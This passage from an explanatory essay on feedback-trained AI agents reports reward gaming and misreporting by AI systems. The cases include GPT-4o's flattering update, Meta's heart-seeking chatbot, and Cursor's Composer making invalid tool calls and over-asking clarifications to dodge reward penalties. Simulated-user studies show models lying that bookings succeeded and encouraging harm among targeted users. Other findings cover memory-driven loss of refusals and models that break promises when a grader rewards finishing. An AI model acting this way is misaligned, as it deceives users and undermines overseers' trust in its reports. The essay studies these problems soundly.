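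where ε is a small permitted margin. On average, then, the software should do little worse than if it had refused every time. In tests, the method refused more often when performance drops were common and approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

The guarantee requires that conditions change only by a limited amount at a time, and that developers learn the right answer for a fresh sample of patients in every period. Feng therefore excludes software that predicts a treatment's effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. The earlier study also excludes software that prescribes treatment. A fitness agent's advice is a kind of treatment, and if a user follows plan A this month, nobody can observe how the same month would have gone under plan B. Developers would need trials that compare groups of users, which take longer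 than checking a diagnosis.

### A change plan for the fitness agent

The FDA's rules cover only software that counts as a medical device, so suppose the company sells the fitness agent as a treatment for high blood pressure. A simplified plan might look like this:

| What the plan must specify | Fitness agent |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the policy every 13 weeks, keeping the reward weights at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 |
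| Test data | Results from a trial with volunteers whose data developers never use for training |
| Comparison | The original and every version approved since |
| Pass mark | No signal more than 0.05 lower, and at least one higher |
| If a version fails | Record the failure and keep the current version |
| After release | Check sleep and injuries every month, and return to the previous version if average sleep falls below 0.7 |

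With fixed weights, freezing the agent between tested versions works as intended. A version that gets users to walk more without losing sleep would pass, with scores of (0.65, 0.8, 0.7) against plan B's (0.6, 0.8, 0.7). Plan A would fail because it lowers the sleep score by 0.3.

Byrnes's paint shaker, which raises only the recorded steps, would also pass under this plan. The test uses the same tracker as the reward, so the agent can raise both by faking steps. The trial should therefore include a measurement that the agent can't easily affect, such as a treadmill test at a clinic.

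### When the reward is what changes

The proposal holds the reward weights fixed, but in Silver and Sutton's scheme user feedback is supposed to change them. By week 13 of the example, the weights favour plan A, so the switch would pass a gate that used the current weights but fail one that used the original weights, even though the agent and its advice are the same in both tests.

Another of the FDA's examples is medical software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows retraining for a particular group of patients, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the measure of what counts as the right answer) from the one in the plan. The manufacturer therefore needs a new authorisation, even though the plan listed the retraining. If the FDA treated the fitness agent's reward like a reference standard, weekly feedback could require 26 new authorisations in half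 a year for a single user.

A developer could instead get approval for a range of weights. Even a limit of 0.05 on how far each weight can move would not prevent the switch to plan A, because the steps weight reaches that limit only in the fifth week, after the switch. Evaluators could discover this before release by checking the extremes of the permitted range. One plan's lead over another is a weighted sum, so it is largest at an extreme, and three weights produce few extremes to check. At 0.45 for steps, 0.35 for sleep and 0.20 for heart-rate health, plan A leads by 0.01. The evaluators could then narrow the range or decide that users should be free to make this choice. A neural network reward function would have far too many settings to check this way.

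The developer could also ask for approval of the rule that turns feedback into new weights. The FDA's questions for manufacturers suggest some room for this, since the parts a plan might change include loss functions, the scores that models learn to minimise in training. But the rule would still have to pass a test, and the developer would have to choose a standard for that test. A test based on the user's original priorities would block changes that the user really wants, while one based on the user's latest ratings would let through whatever those ratings have led to.

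Feng and colleagues encountered a version of this problem with a fixed set of measures. They write that even defining an error is difficult when the ranking of versions keeps changing, because an approval that looks bad next month may look very good the month after. They advise developers to check that the ranking is reasonably stable before relying on their methods. The fitness agent would fail that check because plans A and B swap places in the ranking.

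The EU's test of intended purpose might miss the change, because the agent's purpose would still be to improve fitness, whether it favoured sleep or walking. And if the provider had described the adjustment of the weights in advance, the change might not count as a substantial modification.

Perhaps the best answer for defenders of the gate is to treat a change in the reward as a separate release. Every 13 weeks, the agent could show the user both plans, explain that the new weights would mean more walking and less sleep, and keep the old weights unless the user agreed. In effect, the user would decide whether the change counts as value drift. This would be practical for a few weights and two plans, but much harder for a reward network that affects thousands of decisions.

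Freezing an agent stops its weights from changing, but the agent can still change its user, as the recommender changed Bob. The user's answer in week 13 would come after 13 weeks of the agent's advice.

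## Does learning from feedback correct an agent or corrupt it?

Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct a bad reward, while Byrnes expects a capable agent to exploit that feedback. Several companies have trained language models on their users' reactions, and researchers have watched simpler agents change with experience.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

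The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. Several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the signals' relative weights shape the finished model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked good alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

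Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because thumbs-up ratings were part of both the trial and the new reward. If people rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial.

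OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering version was therefore in wide use for about four days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

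A supporter of Silver and Sutton could point out that two days of real use revealed a problem OpenAI had missed in weeks of preparation, and that user feedback was among the signals the company was watching. But user feedback had probably also helped cause the problem, and OpenAI had released the update because of it, so the company's staff had to decide which feedback to believe.

### Heart reactions at Meta

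A trial at Meta isolated the effect of user feedback better, because the versions it compared differed only in how much that feedback counted. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million past replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They used its predictions as part of the reward for a larger language model, alongside scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (0.3). Each version of the larger model answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

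| Reward weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is a fairly harmless kind of specification gaming. More worryingly, the predictor sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

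The predictor was accurate. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But hearts reflect only part of what users want, so a better predictor of hearts would not have solved the problem. Hearts were also rare. The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, and the users who left none may have liked the new style less.

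Meta's researchers found that giving hearts less weight limited the gaming. They could see the need for this because they had a separate measure of helpfulness from paid annotators. The version that kept saying goodbye was the best of the three when judged by hearts alone.

The trial resembles the two-level scheme, but user feedback shaped the reward only once. The reward was also a prediction of approval rather than a grounded measurement, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, which a cheerful goodbye would not improve.

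### Live training at Cursor

Cursor's code-completion tool, Tab, learns from live use, and the company now trains a coding agent called Composer in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, tests the result and releases it in about five hours. Each version is therefore frozen only briefly between tests. In a trial with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

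Composer also found two ways to game its reward. One involved the tool calls it uses to read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the bad reward. Cursor's engineers responded by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other, subtler case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose reward for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them, and the share of replies with edits fell steeply. The engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function.

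Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk in live training but is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas a programmer with work to finish will object, and each objection works like a bug report. This argument is convincing for failures that a programmer can see, and users now respond to most of Composer's edits within an hour. But in both of these cases the reward favoured the bad behaviour until an engineer changed the rules. Cursor also saw gaming without live users when it trained the later Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, such as rebuilding features that had been deleted from a program.

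### Simulated users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when some users approve of seriously harmful answers. Language models simulated the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

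Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations that resembled therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted to hear that it was fine. In another setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

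In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over this way. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with such users making up only 2% of the total. The model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Someone checking average satisfaction, or even a random sample of conversations, could easily miss this kind of harm.

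Two fixes worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often helped more, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

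The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows how a model responds to such ratings but not how often real people give them. The conversations were also short. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not make the model much more harmful than training over one or two. The results support Byrnes's prediction that agents will exploit feedback, but not yet his prediction that they will make long-term plans to avoid correction.

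Williams and colleagues thought repeating the experiment with real users would be too costly and, in these settings, ethically difficult. The nearest equivalents are the later ChatGPT update and Meta's trial. Both confirm that training on real users' approval can make a model more eager to please at the expense of other goals. Neither company describes checking for harm to a small group of users, so these cases don't show whether real feedback produces the targeting seen in the simulation.

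### Agents that change through memory

In all the cases so far, training changed the model's weights. Agents can also change through the notes they keep. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, counts both as self-evolution. Changes made through notes are easier to undo, because deleting the notes brings back the original model, while a change in the weights is mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

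In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write down strategies that helped. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Fewer than half of the requests it stopped refusing therefore led to working harmful code.

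The closest follow-up, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested seven models on web and household tasks. The agents were given experience of harmless tasks only, but all seven became more likely to carry out harmful ones. On one web test, GPT-4o's compliance with harmful requests rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced its memories with equally long instructions, compliance was 38%, which rules out the length of the text as the main cause. They think the content is responsible, because notes on finished tasks describe how to get things done and never when to refuse. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining.

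These agents had come to put more weight on completing tasks and less on avoiding harm, though nobody had asked them to. This fits the definition of value drift as long as the memories remain. But no user had rewarded a harmful act. The agents received feedback only on tasks they would have been wrong to refuse, so the feedback gave them no reason to keep their restraint.

User ratings played a more direct part in another experiment by Shao and colleagues. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it with ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A single misleading rating was apparently enough to cause the change, but ten requests in one scenario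 are too few to show that such changes are usually sudden.

The researchers also wrote 40 short histories by hand, in which a bad shortcut had earned good ratings. Several leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but none did without the history. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Because the histories were invented, these figures don't show how often an agent would accumulate such a history by itself. *MemEvoBench* (2026) later extended this kind of test to 36 types of risk, such as a medical assistant that remembers a user's report that caffeine cures headaches.

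### Is dropping a costly tool a mistake?

Some changes that researchers call misalignment are not clearly bad. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026; a different Han from the one at Meta) let language models solve maths problems either by reasoning alone, with a penalty of 0.2, or by writing code, with a penalty of 0.7. They had trained one model, a version of Qwen3-4B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.5 for using code. The model then solved easy problems that didn't need code and saw its reward after each one. Its weights stayed fixed, so only its record of these results could change its behaviour.

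After five rounds, the model used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%. Whether this was a mistake depends on the reward for a correct answer. Using the tool subtracts 0.5 more from the reward than reasoning alone does. If a correct answer earns 5.0, the tool is worth using whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. If a correct answer earns 1.2, it has to raise the chance by more than about 42 points. Han and colleagues describe a reward of 5.0 for hard problems, but their sample prompt, which contains a hard problem, lists a reward of 1.2.

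| On hard problems | Without earlier rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 57.3% | 17.2% |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| Average cost | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Average net reward at 5.0 per correct answer | 2.47 | 1.97 |
| Average net reward at 1.2 per correct answer | 0.22 | 0.26 |

At 5.0 the agent gave up a fifth of its reward to save a little effort. At 1.2 it improved slightly, because it had originally used the tool too much, perhaps because its training gave a bonus for using the tool whether or not the problem required it. Between the first and fourth rounds, tool use fell from 41.4% to 22.3% while accuracy stayed at 52.2%. There were only 157 hard problems, so differences of a few points between rounds may be due to chance.

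The experiment also doesn't show why the agent changed. It may have come to care less about accuracy, or it may have wrongly inferred from easy problems that the tool seldom helps. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling the agent how much the tool improves its chances on hard problems. If it went back to using the tool, a mistaken belief would be the better explanation. Either way, the change harms anyone who relies on the agent's answers to hard problems, but a mistaken belief would be easier to correct.

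### Training without human feedback

Shao and colleagues also examined models that changed their own weights. In one method, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Its safety declined gradually over 200 training steps rather than suddenly, as in the refund case. After training with another method, an agent that operates a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Neither method used human ratings.

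*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that learned through reinforcement learning, which changes their weights, with agents that learned by updating their memory, again without human feedback. Over 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the average severity of the agents' answers to harmful requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale under an attack designed to defeat their safeguards. Agents that relied on memory resisted the attack for longer but lost truthfulness faster, possibly because they repeated each other's errors in their notes.

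Wang and colleagues conclude that a group of agents cannot keep improving in isolation and stay safe. Part of their argument is an inequality from information theory:

I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ)

π\* stands for the answers that people would consider safe, Θₜ for the state of the agents after round t, and I for how much one reveals about the other. Agents that learn only from each other can't gain information about what people want. The inequality does allow them to keep all they started with, however, so by itself it doesn't prove that safety must decline. Wang and colleagues add assumptions about rare safe answers disappearing from the training data, and these make a decline likely but not certain.

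This evidence partly supports Silver and Sutton. If agents can lose their restraint without any human feedback, removing users from the process would not protect them, and they need some outside signal to learn what they have lost. The quality of that signal still matters, as the refund case shows.

### How well the repairs worked

Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs. They told an agent with a memory to treat its notes as references and to decide independently. They also tried to repair a system that had reorganised its own work to write better code. That system had come to make three attempts and combine them, and it refused harmful requests less often because the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, even if it was harmful. They added an instruction to consider safety at that step.

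| Repair and measure | Before the change | After the change | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory instruction: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory instruction: successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Memory instruction: unsafe shortcuts taken | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Safety instruction when combining answers: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

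After a model had changed its own weights, a short period of safety training raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

These were first attempts, and better repairs may exist. In the memory experiments, developers could also delete the notes, since the underlying model had not changed. But the agent would then lose any useful experience it had gathered, which was the reason for letting it learn. For example, a fitness agent that had spent five months learning about one user's sleep would have to start again.

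### When feedback itself did the correcting

None of the deployed systems corrected its own reward. People at OpenAI and Cursor found the problem with the help of monitoring and complaints, and Meta's researchers found theirs by comparing versions and reading conversations. In each case, staff then restored an old version, rewrote the reward or changed its weights. GitHub corrected Copilot's objective the same way. These cases support the claim that people can fix a bad reward by trial and error, but not the stronger claim that satisfaction ratings can fix one through an automatic update.

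Feedback alone reversed a behaviour in a game that Han and colleagues ran with eight agents. Each agent chose whether to put money into a shared pool. If enough joined, everyone's money grew by 20%, and if too few did, those who joined lost 20%. The researchers called joining collusion and trained the agents against it. When the pool needed two or four participants, early successes encouraged others, and joining became more common over three rounds. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents, and joining often fell almost to zero.

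Experience reinforced the agents' training in the harder games and undid it in the easier ones. The agents were learning which choices made money, and these were only sometimes the choices the researchers wanted. Whether joining was wrong is also debatable, since the sample prompt describes an ordinary investment and tells each agent to maximise its money. In a separate bargaining experiment, agents trained to keep to an assigned role mostly did so for all six rounds, so experience does not always override training.

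Zhao and colleagues found another partial correction. An agent behaved more safely when its memory included harmful requests it had refused than when it included only completed tasks, but it also began to refuse harmless requests. Feedback on refusals can restore some restraint if the agent receives harmful requests and refuses enough of them to learn from.

Whether a failure persists also depends on the rule for choosing the next version. In the controlled experiments in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), agents came to reuse earlier work in ways that were no longer valid, even without poisoned memories or hostile instructions, and the selection rule determined whether that failure stayed in use. A rule based only on user ratings would have kept Meta's most heart-seeking version, and OpenAI did release its flattering one.

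## What a learning agent comes to value when its reward keeps changing

When Cursor's engineers found a fault in Composer's reward, they rewrote it. But a new reward function changes an agent only through further learning, and the agent may not learn the values the engineers intended. Its values may change more slowly than the reward, or permanently reflect part of the old one. The agent may also have learned to pursue whatever currently earns reward, in which case it will quickly follow every correction, including mistaken ones.

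### Lag and scatter

With the simple learning rule described earlier, a learned value closes only a tenth of the gap to its new target on each visit. Many agents also store past experience and keep training on it so that they don't forget. If that experience includes old rewards, it delays learning further by pulling the agents' values back towards the old target.

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, measured when this kind of memory helps. They compared a learner that trained on every task it had met so far with one that started afresh at each change and trained only on the current task, using the same amount of computation. On photographs whose subjects changed gradually between 2004 and 2014, the learner with full memory was right 68% of the time, and the one that started afresh 47%. On five unrelated sets of images, the learner with full memory did slightly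 worse, at 43% against 47%. On ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or a window, it succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 51% for the learner that started afresh. The robot tasks come closest to a changing reward, because each one requires a different result from the same arm.

Lanzillota and colleagues also work out the long-run cost of remembering for learners that minimise squared error. For a single adjustable number, their formula reduces to

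cost = ½ (θ̄ − θ_now)² + (η/4B) · Var(θ_j)

θ_j is the right answer in period j, θ̄ is the average of the remembered answers and θ_now is the right answer today. η is the size of each learning step and B the number of examples per step. The first term is lag, the penalty for aiming at an average of the past. The second is scatter, which arises because remembered periods disagree and pull successive updates in different directions. A compromise is to remember only a recent window, and a window algorithm that Lanzillota and colleagues tested did better than both extremes under controlled drift.

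The fitness agent shows how large the two effects could be. As before, the reward weight on steps rises evenly from 0.4 to 0.7 over 26 weeks, or by v = 0.3/26 a week. Suppose the agent's effective weight settles on the average of the last m weekly readings. It then lags by v(m − 1)/2, and the remembered readings have a standard deviation of v√((m² − 1)/12). The last column of the table also includes an error of about 0.05 in each reading, because users rate inconsistently.

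| Weekly readings remembered | Lag in week 26 | Scatter (standard deviation) | Effective weight on steps | Typical error with noisy readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.683 | 0.030 |
| 13 | 0.069 | 0.043 | 0.631 | 0.071 |
| 27 (all) | 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.550 | 0.150 |

With a step size of 0.1 and one example per step, lag accounts for 98% of the loss from remembering every reading. Without noise, the agent should therefore remember only the latest reading. With noise, it does best averaging the last four, which smooths out careless ratings without adding much lag. An agent that remembered every reading would switch from plan B (protected sleep) to plan A (long walks) after 6.5 weeks, twice as late as it should under the reward function, while one that remembered four would switch after 4.75 weeks.

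If the user's priorities drift steadily, an agent with full memory always lags behind them by half the total change, so the gap keeps growing. If the priorities vary within a fixed range, the gap stays bounded. Old priorities can also return, as Cossu and colleagues point out, and an agent that has discarded last winter's data will have to relearn what the user wants on dark evenings.

Full memory reduces the agent's error while it relearns after a change, but adds a little error at every step afterwards. Lanzillota and colleagues define a break-even duration as the total reduction in error divided by the error added per step. If memory reduced error by 6 points in total and then added 0.2 points a day, its advantage would be gone after 30 days.

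An engineer can remove much of this lag when the rewards are grounded. The agent's records contain the steps and hours of sleep, so a program can recompute each old week's reward under today's weights. Satisfaction ratings don't allow this, because the user gave them by the standards they held at the time.

### Networks that become worse at learning

All of these figures assume that the agent learns as readily in its sixth month as in its first, but neural networks often become less able to learn new things as they train. This problem, called loss of plasticity, became widely known in 2024 through work by Dohare, Sutton and colleagues. They trained networks by standard methods on long series of tasks and found that the networks eventually learned no better than much simpler ones. Randomly resetting a small share of little-used units kept the networks able to learn.

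The forgetful learner in Lanzillota and colleagues' experiments avoids the problem by resetting its whole network at every change. A fitness agent could do that too, but it would lose everything it knew about its user.

Suppose loss of plasticity cut the agent's correction size from 0.1 to 0.02. The agent would then need 35 visits instead of seven to close half the gap to a new reward, and 114 instead of 22 to close 90% of it. With one visit a day, the reward could change only about once every 16 weeks if the agent were to close 90% of each gap before the next change. A user who saw no response might also complain more forcefully and push the reward weights too far. Slower learning would also protect the agent from bad changes in the reward, so it isn't always harmful.

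### Old values that survive a new reward

Lag eventually disappears if the reward stops changing, but some learned values remain. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Agents gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. After three million steps, most agents trained for another three million with a different object as the goal.

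Brown and Young then placed the agents in mazes containing two objects, usually neither of them a training goal, and recorded which one each agent reached first. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object was enough to predict which one would be reached first more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. An agent's history could therefore give it something like stable preferences, even about objects it had never been rewarded for reaching.

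Features of the original goal kept their value after the second stage, even when the new goal did not share them. When the goals shared a feature, it became more valuable and hindered learning about the new goal's other features. Brown and Young connect this to loss of plasticity. Here, though, what the agent learned from earlier success interferes with new learning, and the network may still be able to learn other things.

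To see how this happens, suppose in a simplified case that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and that training raises both equally until the rewarded object is worth 1. Brown and Young's model is more detailed, but they show that it also works roughly by making the adjustment the current goal requires and leaving other values alone.

| Training history | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
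|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At the start of the second stage, the agent already values a black cross at 0.5 because of its shape, so it has only half as much left to learn. It ends up valuing red twice as much as black, although red objects have brought no reward since the first stage. It would choose a red ring over a black one. Reversing the order of training would reverse this preference. Brown and Young found strong effects of order when two goals shared a feature.

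The fitness agent might keep an old value in the same way. Suppose its reward at first counts only steps, and the user later corrects it to measure how quickly their heart rate recovers after exercise. Long walks improve both, so the agent keeps recommending them and getting a good reward. If the user then injures a knee, the agent may still favour walking over swimming, because nothing since the correction has taught it that steps no longer count. This is goal misgeneralisation, and the mistaken value comes from the old reward.

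The maze experiments probably overstate how much of an agent's old values would survive if it learned from one long stream of experience. In the runs described here, only the new goal was present during the second stage, so the agents never learned that the old one no longer gave reward. A fitness agent would keep encountering most of its old options and learn how much reward they now give. Its old values are most likely to persist for rare situations, such as injuries, and for options it no longer tries. The rewards in the mazes also changed only once. Twenty-six small changes could leave traces of many old rewards or gradually erase them, and these results don't show which would happen.

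Persistence is useful when the early values are good. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and later harmful training eroded the new traits less than it otherwise would have. Developers may therefore want some values to resist changes in the reward and others, such as the importance of steps, to change with it.

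### Agents that pursue whatever earns reward

A reward-seeking agent would have neither of these problems. It would do whatever currently earns reward, so its behaviour would change as soon as it noticed a change in the reward. But nobody can identify such an agent by watching it behave well, because an agent that seeks reward and one that aims to help will do the same things while the reward matches what people want.

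Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a language model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers counted how often each used double quotation marks.

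If R is the share of programs with a given feature f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

The logit of a share R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R), which keeps the measure sensitive when a share is close to 0 or 1. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. They set the grader's preference against someone else's because, in early trials, models that read about only one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it.

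To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks.

They then applied the test to four saved copies from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The copies' choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

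The choice of quotation marks is harmless, so another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then received a task it could complete only with that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and a leadership that wanted the task finished.

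| | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | 40% | 87% |
| Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |
| Odds of breaking the promise, first case relative to second | 2.1 times | 68 times |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing made little difference to the late copy, which had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, but the belief that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying. The model would respond strongly to a developer's attempts to correct it. But its honesty depended on a belief about the grader, and could disappear if the model concluded that nobody was grading honesty any more. The pattern also appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

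Learning to cheat appears to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards its grader's preference. The researchers tested two models that others had trained to exploit flaws in their tests. On one style of code, the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce this result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to explain why, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to produce the effect.

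An agent may also seek reward only in situations that resemble training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model cheated often on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary version when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It became willing to help when the researchers added a visible grader and told the model that it would be graded. A fitness agent built on such a model could always be in that situation, because its user never stops rating it.

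### How selection could favour reward-seeking

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, starts from a simple principle about training. A pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that leads training to reinforce it, and common patterns have an advantage over rare ones. If training makes each answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, the share of answers with a trait s changes at each update by

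Δ(average of s) = η · Cov(s, r)

where r is the reward, η the size of the update and Cov the covariance, which is positive when the trait and high rewards tend to occur together. The trait need not cause the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies a simulation built to isolate this possibility, in which an answer's hidden quality determines its chance of reward and the trait is merely more common among good answers. Suppose 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones have a cheerful tone, half of all answers are good, and only good answers earn a reward of 1. The covariance is 0.05, so an update with η = 1 raises the share of cheerful answers from 50% to 55%, although the reward ignores tone.

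For reward-seeking, the trait is either present or absent. If a share p of attempts involve it, and such attempts earn R on average while others earn L, the equation becomes

Δp = η · p(1 − p)(R − L)

When reward-seeking is rare, it spreads slowly even if it earns more reward. With p at 1%, an advantage of 0.2 and η = 1, one update adds only about 0.2 percentage points. Meanwhile, the agent improves its ordinary habits, which shrinks the advantage. On a single task, those habits can become good enough to stop reward-seeking from taking over.

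*Physics of RL*, a theoretical essay, argues that varied training favors reward-seeking over ordinary habits. A habit such as checking for a missing bracket helps on few tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards could help on almost all of them. Suppose progress on one task carries over to every other task at a rate of 20% for reward-seeking and 2% for ordinary habits. With one task, both are learned at the same basic speed. With 26 tasks, reward-seeking is learned at 1 + 25 × 0.20 = 6 times that speed and ordinary habits at 1.5 times. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was very rare at first, as long as there were enough different tasks. The number of tasks required followed a roughly straight line when plotted against reward-seeking's starting probability on logarithmic scales.

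*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for comparing and testing arguments of this kind. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it across several training set-ups.

*Physics of RL* acknowledges that the simpler model makes some doubtful assumptions. The model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and it assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help an agent that also thinks about the grader. In the comments, one reader objected that if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in each task, the agent might do better to work on that skill. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motives could do equally well in training, and considers it far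 from certain that any of them will arise.

Another reader asked whether the theory predicts that an agent trained on the fitness reward would seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise, or simply give good advice. The essay's author replied that a reward-seeker might give good advice, for instance by considering what a good grader would reward. The theory concerns the reasoning behind an agent's behaviour and doesn't establish that the behaviour will be bad.

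### From varied tasks to a reward that varies over time

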